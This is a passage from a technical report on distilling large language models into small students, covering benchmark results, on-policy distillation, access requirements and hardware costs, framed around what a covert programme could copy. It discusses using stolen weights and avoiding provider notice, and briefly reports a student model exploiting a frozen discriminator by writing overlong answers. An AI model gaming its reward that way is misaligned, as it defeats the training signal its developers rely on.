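| – after both sets | 39.4 | 54.7 | 36.6 | 48.7 |

Giving Qwen a page of relevant facts, without further training, raised its GPQA score by 12 points, compared with 5.5 points from training it on nearly a million traces. Doing both added 19 points. On LabBench, training on the traces hardly helped Qwen.

Training on mathematics alone raised the GPQA scores of both models, apparently because learning to reason at length made them better at recalling what they already knew. Li, Liu and colleagues tested the models on the facts that appeared in the students' traces. The original models knew these facts about as well as the trained ones did (72.3% against 73.0% for Qwen), which suggests that the students had picked up little new science in training.

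A student that fails alone but passes the open-book exam with R1's facts may lack those facts, or it may have learned them but failed to recall them. R1's selection is also a hint, because it shows which facts matter. The 12 points are therefore best read as an upper limit on how much missing knowledge lowers the student's score. For someone using the student without R1, though, it makes no difference whether the student never learned a fact or can't recall it.

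### Looking facts up

A small model can also search a reference library instead of relying on its memory. In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5 students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to do this. The teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, worked as an agent, a model that acts in steps and sees the result of each action. At each step it wrote brief reasoning and some code, which could do a calculation or search a copy of Wikipedia. The students trained on the teacher's correct runs from just 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems.

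On HotpotQA, where each question requires two connected facts, the teacher scored 56.4% with its tools and 36.8% from memory. With tools, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 54.4%, the 3-billion one 49.4% and the 1.5-billion one 45.6%, so even a student with a twentieth of the teacher's parameters beat the teacher working from memory. Students of the same sizes trained only to reason from memory scored between 24% and 31%.

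Much of the gain came from access to Wikipedia. When Kang and colleagues gave passages fetched in advance to the students trained to answer from memory, the 3-billion-parameter student rose from 26.8% to 40.6%. Learning to search for itself added the other nine points. The students that used tools also had extra compute, because they generated eight candidate actions at every step and chose one whose code ran and gave the most common result.

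Tools didn't help on every benchmark. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 67.8% with tools and 72.6% without them. The students also fell further behind the teacher on longer searches. On MuSiQue, which requires connecting three facts, the teacher scored 25.2%, the 7-billion-parameter student 19.4% and the 0.5-billion-parameter student 5.6%. None of these runs lasted more than five steps.

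### Web agents

Skill at longer tasks is harder to copy because mistakes accumulate. A web agent might need to find three products in an online shop, buy each one and report the confirmation codes, which takes tens of steps. If a task takes 30 steps and any serious mistake ruins it, an agent that makes such a mistake on 1% of steps finishes 74% of its tasks, while one that does so on 3% finishes 40%.

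Copying a teacher's successful runs makes this worse. The student is trained only on pages that a competent agent visits, so its first wrong click takes it to a page its training didn't cover. In the worst case, the expected total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, addressed this using only a closed teacher's text output. They first fine-tuned the student on successful runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The student then attempted the training tasks. GPT-5.5 read each failed run, identified the first mistake, and rewrote the student's reasoning and actions from that step on.

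GPT-5.5 also had to imitate the student's writing style from three samples. Otherwise, much of the training would teach the student the teacher's phrasing rather than the corrected decision. The training gave more weight to sentences that made the right action more likely.

They tested the students on TimeWarp, a set of simulated websites in the designs of different periods. These are the success rates on the version used for training:

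| Model | Before training | Copying the teacher's runs | Reinforcement learning | Teacher edits the student's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.0 | 29.8 | 30.4 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.6 | 25.2 | 26.5 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.6 | 29.4 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (teacher) | 70.9 | – | – | – |

The best students started with scores of almost zero and reached a little over half of the teacher's score. More parameters didn't help, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen beat the 9-billion one. The style of the corrections mattered a good deal. When GPT-5.5 wrote them in its own style, the 4-billion-parameter student reached only 33.0%.

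The choice of teacher also mattered. The score was 33.3% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the editor and 26.9% with the open-weight Qwen3.8 27B. A group that can run only modest open-weight teachers would lose much of the benefit, at least with this method.

On Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, every student scored below 8%, and most of the successes were on easy tasks. Small models can do much better. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes Microsoft agents that score 63.4% on the same benchmark with 9 billion parameters and 72.3% with 27 billion. They learned from runs generated by stronger models, including GPT-5.4, across many environments and verified by automatic checkers.

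The test set-ups may differ, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 55-point gap. The likelier cause is that Ishmam and Marino trained on a narrow set of simulated sites. Broad training data needn't be expensive. *Fara-7B* (2025), which describes an earlier Microsoft agent, reports a cost of about $1 per verified run.

### Coding agents

Software agents have a similar job. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent gets a real bug report and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes the project's tests. *SERA* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a 32-billion-parameter agent that solves 54.2% of these problems after training on synthetic runs. Generating the runs and training on them cost $2,000 and took 40 GPU-days, or two and a half days on 16 GPUs.

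Smaller student models can also be useful. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports scores of 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter agent and 63.5% for one with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, compared with 58.4% for OpenAI's o3. Both agents were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their scores are not due to distillation alone.

Training on a teacher's runs can even make a student worse if it is already good. In *SWE-OPD*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on runs by the larger Qwen3.6-27B, including failed ones. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 57.9% to 54.8%, and its scores on two other coding benchmarks also fell. Keeping only successful runs would probably have prevented some of the loss, as the group acknowledges.

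On-policy distillation, in which the student made its own attempts and the teacher scored every token, raised the student to between 60.5% and 61.7%. In a version that used less compute, the group collected the student's attempts and the teacher's scores only once, before training. On a different set of training tasks, this version took 416 GPU-hours, equivalent to 26 hours on 16 GPUs, and the better of two variants reached 63.7%.

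These gains are modest, and most of the final score came from the model as Alibaba published it. Without further training, Qwen3.5-9B scored higher than SERA's 32-billion-parameter agent, although the test conditions probably differed. A group that wants a small coding agent may therefore gain more from downloading a newer model than from distilling into an older one.

### How the skills compare

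| Skill | How well it transfers | Student size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and tone of a chatbot | Almost completely | 7–13 billion | Gudibande and colleagues: list use nearly matches ChatGPT's |
| Contest mathematics | Very well | 7 billion and up, less well below | R1's students; Boizard and colleagues |
| Broad factual knowledge | Hardly at all through fine-tuning | 7–13 billion | Gudibande and colleagues: factual recall fell after broad imitation |
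| Scientific problem-solving | Partly, with recall of facts as a bottleneck | 7–8 billion | Li, Liu and colleagues: GPQA up 5.5 to 11 points from traces, 19 to 27 with facts as well |
| Looking facts up in a few steps | Well | 3–7 billion | Kang and colleagues: 49–54% against the teacher's 56% |
| Tasks on simulated websites | About half of the teacher's success rate | 4–9 billion | Ishmam and Marino: 35–41% against 71% |
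| Tasks on live websites | Poorly from narrow data, apparently well from broad data | 4–27 billion | Ishmam and Marino: under 8%; *Fara-1.5*: 63–72% |
| Repairing software | Small gains for students that are already strong | 9 billion | He and colleagues: 57.9% to at most 63.7% |

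## Qwen3's small models and the access each kind of distillation needs

A coding agent got worse when He and colleagues trained it on a stronger model's runs, but improved when the stronger model scored the agent's own attempts. Alibaba had used the second method, called on-policy distillation, to train its small Qwen3 models in 2025. It produces better students than reinforcement learning with much less computation, but it requires more than the teacher's text. So what a hidden programme can copy depends partly on the kind of access it has to the teacher.

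### Strong-to-weak training

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two routes through post-training. Alibaba put its largest models through four stages: fine-tuning on reasoning traces, reinforcement learning on 3,995 checkable problems, fine-tuning that added a mode for quick answers without a trace, and reinforcement learning on general tasks. Six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, skipped all this and learned from the larger ones in two stages:

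1. **Off-policy.** Alibaba fine-tuned the student on answers that the teachers had written, some with reasoning traces and some without.
2. **On-policy.** The student wrote its own answers, and training moved its logits towards those that Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B computed for the same text.

To measure the effect of the on-policy stage, Alibaba took an 8-billion-parameter student that had finished the off-policy stage and continued its training in two ways, using only mathematics and programming questions.

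| Training of the 8B student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy stage only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not published |
| + reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test, and Alibaba's claim that it took about a tenth of the GPU-hours is correct for this comparison. On 16 chips, the distillation run would take under five days and the reinforcement learning run would take 47. But the 1,800 GPU-hours cover only the on-policy stage, not the off-policy stage, the pretraining, or the teacher's reinforcement learning. Alibaba also says that its small models needed a tenth of the GPU-hours of the full four-stage process, which this experiment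 doesn't test.

Alibaba adds that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, but reinforcement learning did not. That would fit what Yue and colleagues found for DeepSeek's students, but the evidence is slight. With 64 attempts per problem, the student's score rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, a gain of one problem out of 30 on each test.

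The finished students compare well with DeepSeek's:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (teacher) | 85.7 | 81.5 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-32B (teacher) | 81.4 | 72.9 | 68.4 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.4 | 70.9 | 65.8 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.3 | 70.4 | 64.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 67.3 | 62.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.8 | 65.6 | 55.9 | 54.2 |
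| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 36.8 | 40.1 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.7 | 15.1 | 27.9 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 49.6 | 62.1 | 54.5 |

The 4-billion-parameter student beat DeepSeek's 32-billion one by 16 points on AIME 2025 and roughly matched it at programming, but fell short of it on GPQA. The training method doesn't account for the whole gain, because the base models had improved too. Before any post-training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 60.8% on MATH, against 57.7% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek started from.

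### Three losses and a three-word vocabulary

Suppose a model is partway through a problem and its vocabulary has only three tokens. "Add" and "sum" are equally good ways to continue, and "guess" leads to a wrong answer. The teacher and two possible students give them these probabilities:

| Next token | Teacher (p) | Broad student (q) | Narrow student (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| add | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
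| sum | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| guess | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The losses rate the two students quite differently:

| Loss | Formula | Broad student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, if the teacher wrote "add" | −log q(add) | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Cross-entropy, if the teacher wrote "sum" | −log q(sum) | 0.92 | 2.41 |
| Forward divergence | sum of p × log(p/q) | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Reverse divergence | sum of q × log(q/p) | 0.43 | 0.38 |

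Sequence-level distillation uses cross-entropy on the token the teacher sampled. A single example doesn't show that the other good token was almost as likely, so the narrow student's loss is either 0.11 or 2.41, depending on which one the teacher sampled. Over many examples this variation averages out, so training on text pulls the student towards the teacher's full probabilities, as training on logits does, but with more noise.

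Logit-level distillation removes that noise by comparing all three probabilities at once. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and can be computed in two directions. Forward divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalises the narrow student for neglecting "sum". Reverse divergence weights each token by the student's probability, so it penalises the broad student for writing "guess" so often. A small student can't reproduce everything a large teacher might write, and reverse divergence lets it learn one good continuation instead of covering all of them badly.

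On-policy distillation usually uses the reverse divergence too, but computes it on text that the student wrote. Many implementations score only the token the student chose, with a reward of log p − log q. The broad student gets a reward of log 0.01 − log 0.20, or −3.0, for writing "guess" and +0.2 for writing "add". The average reward over the student's choices is the negative of the reverse divergence, so raising the reward brings the student closer to the teacher.

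Developers often combine these losses. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) first trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 20,000 solutions written by Qwen3-30B-A3B, weighting cross-entropy and forward divergence equally. The small model then attempts each of 50,000 other problems four times and trains on those attempts with reverse divergence.

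### Learning from the student's own mistakes

In the toy example, the broad student writes "guess" 20% of the time and the teacher 1%. Over ten such choices, the student has an 89% chance of going wrong at least once, and the teacher about 10%. A student trained only on the teacher's text then has the same problem as the web agents that copied successful runs, because one error leads to unfamiliar text, where it makes more errors.

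In on-policy training, the teacher scores text that the student wrote, so the scores cover the student's own mistakes and can show it how to recover from them. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares the options to learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster play in positions that a novice never reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves.

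In the company's example, a small Qwen3 model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The larger Qwen3 model that scored the answer gave its heaviest penalties to words that began a wrong line of reasoning. It hardly penalised the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

However, a teacher can only score what the student writes. If the student almost never produces a useful idea, there is nothing to reinforce, so Alibaba and others fine-tune on the teacher's text first. The token-by-token reward is also brittle on very long answers, according to research summarised in *On Policy Distillation* (jianyuh, 2026).

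### The replication and the models of 2026

Thinking Machines Lab repeated Alibaba's result in October 2025. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples from the OpenThoughts collection, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. These steps took 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about seven hours on 16 H100s, counting the teacher's computation as if the teacher were Qwen3-32B.

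The company estimates that gaining the same ten points through more fine-tuning would have taken 9 times as much computation if the examples already existed, and 30 times as much if they had to be generated. But both ratios rely on extrapolating a trend from 400,000 examples to 2 million, and the company did not test whether the trend holds that far.

The teacher in this experiment was the finished Qwen3-8B, because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model. The student was the base version of Qwen3-8B, so the replication shows how fast a model can learn a skill from another of the same size and origin. Alibaba's results are better evidence that a small model can learn this way from a much larger one.

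Wu, Han and Cai's *Lightning OPD* has since cut the computation further by collecting the teacher's scores once, before training, so the teacher doesn't have to run alongside the student. It brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 69.9% on AIME 2024 in 30 GPU-hours, or about two hours on 16 GPUs, apparently not counting the initial fine-tuning. The method works only if the same teacher wrote the text for the fine-tuning stage. With two different teachers, the stored scores train the student in a slightly wrong direction, and more training doesn't correct it.

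Small students need only modest hardware. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), each run with Qwen3 models used a single H100. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) used 8 for a 1.7-billion-parameter student but 32 for students of 4 and 8 billion, twice what the two servers hold. A group with 16 could presumably run the same job more slowly. The software is also available. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes adding the method to a training package and testing it with a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on one server of eight Nvidia B200s.

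The largest developers now use on-policy distillation to combine several expert models into one. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate experts in fields such as mathematics and programming for DeepSeek-V4, then distilled them all into a single model. Nvidia used more than ten such teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. These teachers are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model. Combining experts this way solves the problem that a model trained on one skill after another tends to lose the earlier ones. The method is less useful to a hidden programme, which would have to pay for the reinforcement learning that creates each expert.

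### What the programme must hold

Sequence-level distillation needs only text generated by the teacher. The programme can collect that text once or download an existing collection, and then needs no further access to the teacher. The teacher and student can use different vocabularies, because the student's tokenizer splits the text into its own tokens.

For logit-level distillation, the teacher's and student's vocabularies should match. If the teacher splits "cryptocurrency" into three tokens and the student splits it into two, their probabilities refer to different pieces of text. Researchers have developed ways to align mismatched vocabularies, but these add complexity and lose some information. The problem doesn't arise within the Qwen3 family, whose models share one vocabulary of 151,936 tokens.

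Storing the probabilities also takes a lot of space. A full set takes about 300 kilobytes per token of text at 2 bytes each, so DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens would need 1.3 petabytes. Developers often keep only the probabilities of the most likely tokens for this reason. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) describes what information such a list lacks unless it has more entries than the model's width, which is 4,096 for Qwen3-8B. Someone who has the teacher's weights can instead store its final internal state, 4,096 numbers per token, and rebuild all the logits from it using about 1.2 billion FLOP per token.

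On-policy distillation needs less data per token but more access to the teacher. The shortcut described above uses one number per token, the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. The teacher can compute these numbers for a whole answer in a single pass, which is much faster than generating an answer. But the student has to write the text first, so the teacher must be available throughout training, or at least once after the student has made its attempts.

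| Method | What the programme needs | Hosted service | Open weights | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level | The teacher's text, collected once | Yes, but the provider may hide the reasoning traces | Yes | Yes |
| Logit-level on the teacher's text | Probabilities for all or many tokens, and a matching vocabulary | Rarely, since most leading services return only text | Yes, easiest within one model family | Yes, but the vocabulary may match no available student |
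| On-policy with the teacher's probabilities | A teacher that scores the student's text, and a matching vocabulary | Only if the service scores text that users submit | Yes, with enough memory for the teacher | Yes, with the same memory and vocabulary problems |
| On-policy from text alone | The teacher's answers, and for some methods its comments during training | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Stolen weights are therefore less convenient than they seem, because a programme that stole a leading closed model would have all its logits but probably no small base model with the same vocabulary. Fine-tuning a small model on text the stolen model generates would avoid this problem. With an open-weight teacher, the programme might not need its own hardware, because Thinking Machines Lab's training service, Tinker, scores submitted text with the open models it hosts. Using Tinker would be an obvious risk for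 a secret group.

### On-policy training from text alone

The leading closed models mostly return only text, so several groups have looked for ways to train a student on its own attempts without the teacher's probabilities.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, 2025) used a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. They collected 200,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, fine-tuned the student on them, and then trained the student and discriminator against each other. The discriminator's loss is −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)), where D is its score for an answer and σ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The student's reward is D, so it learns to write answers that the discriminator scores like GPT-5-Chat's. They call this method generative adversarial distillation.

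The discriminator has to keep learning. When Ye, Dong and colleagues froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

In *SODA* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues dropped the discriminator. They had the untrained student answer every question once and paired each answer with GPT-5-Chat's. They briefly fine-tuned the student on GPT-5-Chat's answers, then applied preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Their method matched or beat the adversarial method in 15 of 16 comparisons and took about 4 hours instead of 40 on eight H100s.

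Using bad answers from other models instead of the student's own lowered scores by one to two points. Fresh answers from the partly trained student also made the results worse. Chen and colleagues argue that this happened because these answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. If so, a student may need to train on its own characteristic mistakes but not on its latest ones.

In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the teacher writes a marking scheme for each problem. It sees four of its own answers and eight attempts by the student, and writes 4 to 12 criteria that its answers tend to meet and the student's don't. It then marks every attempt against these criteria, and the weighted share an attempt meets becomes its reward in reinforcement learning. In one example, an attempt with sound algebra but an incomplete proof scored 0.77,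 and one that invented a derivation scored 0.23. With a single overall mark instead, their scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55.

In *EvoOPD*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked the teacher, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, to locate the error in each failed attempt and write a hint without giving away the answer. The student then rereads its attempt with the hint, and training penalises more heavily any words around the error that the hint makes less probable. The student's probabilities with the hint thus replace the token-level scores that the teacher can't supply. The program also keeps a set of rules for what to ask the teacher and revises them as the student improves.

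| Method | Student and test | Before | Plain fine-tuning | With the method | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (Ye, Dong and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B, chat answers | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.7 |
| SODA (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B, chat answers | 48.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| Marking schemes (Hong and colleagues) | Qwen3 4B, four mathematics contests | 15.6 | 17.3 | 45.9 | 56.5 |
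| EvoOPD (Zhu and colleagues) | Qwen3 4B, six mathematics contests | 16.5 | 16.5 | 40.4 | – |

The chat scores are weak evidence of ability. GPT-4o graded the answers against its own, with 50 meaning equally good, and only three points separated GPT-5-Chat from the untrained 7-billion-parameter student. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with SODA scored slightly above its teacher. This looks like the mistake people made with Vicuna in 2023, when judges rewarded style. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) also improved a chat model beyond fine-tuning using only a fixed set of the teacher's answers. Its win rate against the original model rose from 79.0% to 85.8%, but the judge was again a language model.

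The mathematics scores are checked against correct answers, but they exaggerate the gains in a different way, because both groups tested Qwen3 with its reasoning mode switched off. Hong and colleagues raised the 4-billion-parameter student's AIME 2024 score from 24.2% to 65.0% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the teacher. With reasoning switched on, the same student scored 70.4% before this training. Training in that mode raised its score to 75.4%, and its GPQA score rose by only 1.5 points. Much of the larger gain probably came from drawing out reasoning the model could already do.

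Plain fine-tuning was also a weak baseline here. Alibaba had already distilled these students, so training them on a few thousand more answers added almost nothing, whereas R1's traces had raised the scores of less prepared models by tens of points. Reinforcement learning with an answer key and no teacher was a stronger baseline. It raised the score of Zhu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student from 16.5% to 35.7%, so the teacher's hints account for fewer than five of the 24 points gained when they were included. For the 8-billion-parameter student, the hints added 14 of the 30 points gained.

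### How much withholding logits protects

Hong and colleagues ran the most direct test. Using the same student and problems, they compared training on the probabilities of an open-weight teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with training on its marking schemes. The student averaged 32.8% over four contests with the probabilities and 45.9% with the marking schemes. Training on marking schemes also took only 5.5 hours to reach the best AIME 2024 score that training on probabilities achieved in 34.4 hours.

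The teacher's probabilities seem to be a poor guide to correctness. Ranking a correct attempt against an incorrect one by these probabilities put the correct attempt first only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. Ranking by the marking schemes put it first 90% of the time. The teacher apparently gave high probabilities to fluent but faulty reasoning.

This result covers one small student on contest mathematics with reasoning switched off. The ranking test also used only the teacher's probabilities, whereas on-policy distillation subtracts the student's as well. Alibaba's large gains show that logits can be a very good training signal, but this result makes it hard to argue that a programme needs them.

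Withholding logits mainly makes copying slower and more conspicuous. By Thinking Machines Lab's figures, a student can gain ten points in seven hours if a teacher scores its work, but would need almost three days of further fine-tuning on ready-made text to gain the same amount. A group with two servers could manage that, but the text would run to tens of billions of tokens, and a provider might well notice one customer buying that much. The newer text-only methods need far less. Zhu and colleagues used 187 million teacher tokens for a mathematics run, and Hong and colleagues put the cost of theirs at about $1,500. However, these methods make the student depend on the service throughout training, so the provider can cut it off partway.

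A programme could also fine-tune on a closed model's text and then use an open-weight teacher for the on-policy stage. The finding in *Lightning OPD* suggests that mixing teachers lowers quality somewhat, at least when the programme stores the teacher's scores in advance. No provider can block the on-policy stage, because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can compute its logits.

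## Running an open-weight teacher on private hardware

If a hidden programme runs an open-weight teacher on its own servers, no provider can log its requests or cut off its access. It has to download the weights once, which takes about an hour and a half for DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. After that, it needs enough memory to hold the model and enough time to generate the training text.

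### Memory for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1's 671 billion parameters at 8-bit precision, so the weights take up about 671 GB. A 4-bit version takes up about 336 GB, or slightly more in practice.

For each trace it is writing, the model also needs memory for a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. R1 compresses these results to 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At 2 bytes per number, that is 70 KB per token, or 0.42 GB for a finished trace of 6,000 tokens and 2.3 GB for one of 32,768. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Discoverer supercomputing centre, estimates that this kind of compression makes the cache about ten times smaller.

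| Hardware | Total memory | Left after 8-bit R1 | Left after 4-bit R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB300s (288 GB each) | 576 GB | does not fit | 240 GB |
| 8 H100s (80 GB each) | 640 GB | does not fit | 304 GB |
| 8 H200s (141 GB each) | 1,128 GB | 457 GB | 792 GB |
| 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 609 GB | 944 GB |

R1 as published fits on one server with eight H200s or two servers with eight H100s each. If the software uses a tenth of the memory, the sixteen H100s also have room for about 2,300 traces in progress at once.

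They get that much room only if the software divides the work sensibly. The simplest method splits every layer across all the chips, which makes each answer fast, but every chip must hold its own copy of the compressed cache. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, warns that this method has low total throughput because it limits the effective size of the cache. For generating data, it is better to give each chip its own traces and share only the experts.

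### Memory for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is among the strongest open-weight successors to R1, which is nearly two years old. Moonshot AI released the weights in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with more post-training, so K3's memory requirements are a good guide to those of K3.1 Pro.

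K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the published version is already compressed. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the downloaded files at 1,561 GB. The weights would take 1,400 GB at exactly 4 bits each, but every group of 32 also needs a shared scaling factor, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists several parts that Moonshot left uncompressed, including the attention layers.

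Holding that would take at least 20 H100s, which in practice means three servers. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a set of instructions for running the model, uses two servers with 16 H200s in total, which have 2,256 GB of memory. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* uses 32 H200s for one copy of the model. A single server of eight B300s, with 288 GB each, can also hold the model, though the vLLM developers say it barely fits. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, but that advice is for companies serving many customers.

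An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 but has 76% more memory. Sixteen H200s therefore count as sixteen H100-equivalents, yet they can run a teacher four times the size of R1. A limit on computing capacity alone doesn't account for the extra memory. A server of eight B300s counts as about 18 H100-equivalents.

Long traces take less memory with K3 than with R1 because only 24 of K3's 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. The other 69 keep a fixed-size summary. Based on the published dimensions, a 32,768-token trace needs a little over 1 GB, about half as much as with R1.

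A group with only sixteen H100s could use Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 instead. It has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists eight H200s as enough for the 4-bit version.

### Why generation is slow

Generation is slow because the chip has to read the parameters from memory for every new token. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB a second. A dense model with 32 billion parameters takes up 32 GB at 8 bits per parameter, so the chip can read the whole model about 105 times a second. Generating one trace at a time therefore produces about 105 tokens a second and uses less than 1% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

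The remedy is to generate traces in batches, so that each reading of the parameters serves many traces. For this model, arithmetic would take longer than reading once a batch reached around 150 traces. Mixture-of-experts models need far larger batches, as Kwon explains in a lecture on vLLM. R1 sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, so each expert handles only one token in 32 on average. Giving every expert 150 tokens at a time takes about 32 × 150, or 4,800 traces, twice as many as the sixteen H100s can hold. Reading the caches slows the chips further.

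Larger batches raise a GPU's total throughput but slow the output each user receives. When the research firm SemiAnalysis measured R1, an H100 processed 154 tokens a second in total with each user receiving 97, and 739 with each user receiving 45. A chatbot user would notice the slower output, but a programme generating training data can run every trace slowly and use the largest batch that fits.

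Software can recover some of the lost speed. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. This raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second in vLLM's tests. The gain is smaller with large batches, because the chips then have less idle arithmetic capacity. DeepSeek used a version of the technique in R1's training partly to finish the longest traces sooner, because a few long ones can delay a whole batch.

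### How long 800,000 samples take

R1 processed up to 1,376 tokens a second per chip on the H100, 2,965 on the H200 and 13,430 on the newer B200, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B200*. These totals appear to include the tokens in the questions. Each test question had about 8,000 tokens and each answer about 1,000, so only about a ninth of the total would be new text, or about 153 tokens a second per H100.

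MLPerf, an industry benchmark, provides a better measurement for long reasoning traces. *AI Inference*, a list of Nvidia's results, reports 420,659 tokens a second for R1 on a rack of 72 GB300s.

The table applies these rates to traces of 6,000 tokens. At that length, 800,000 traces contain 4.8 billion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek's 4.3 billion.

| Hardware | New tokens per second | 1,000 samples | 800,000 samples | If half the tokens are thrown away | If three-quarters are |
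|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2,450 | 41 minutes | 23 days | 45 days | 91 days |
| 8 H200s | 2,640 | 38 minutes | 21 days | 42 days | 84 days |
| 8 B200s | 11,900 | 8 minutes | 5 days | 9 days | 19 days |
| 72 GB300s | 420,659 | a few minutes | 3 hours | 6 hours | 13 hours |

By the FLOP formula, the sixteen H100s could generate all 4.8 billion tokens in under 16 hours, but the measured rate is about 35 times slower. Generation is therefore the longest job for a group with two servers. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on DeepSeek's samples takes three days, while generating a similar set takes weeks. Generating even the pool of 59,029 traces from which Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 would take about 32 hours, compared with one hour by the formula.

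The estimates for H100s and H200s are probably pessimistic, because a contest problem has only a few hundred tokens, so the chips would spend much less time processing prompts. On the other hand, SemiAnalysis took the best result from any configuration, and some of those spanned several servers.

A skilled team can do better, judging by the 5,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek needed for its fine-tuning data. Those hours cost about $10,000 and were only 3% of the 147,000 that *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports for R1 and R1-Zero together. DeepSeek averaged 240 tokens a second per chip, counting only the tokens it kept, whereas the benchmark rate of 153 per H100 includes tokens that would later be discarded. At DeepSeek's rate, 16 chips would take about two weeks to produce the 4.8 billion tokens, including the time spent on discarded attempts. But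 DeepSeek could use larger batches because it could spread R1 over many more chips. A less experienced group with only 16 chips will probably need one to three months.

Discarding wrong answers takes more time than the success rate suggests, because wrong attempts tend to be longer. Boizard and colleagues found them to be 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones, so a teacher that fails half the time has to write 2.5 to 3 times as many tokens as the group keeps. A group short on time could skip this filter, at least for a small student.

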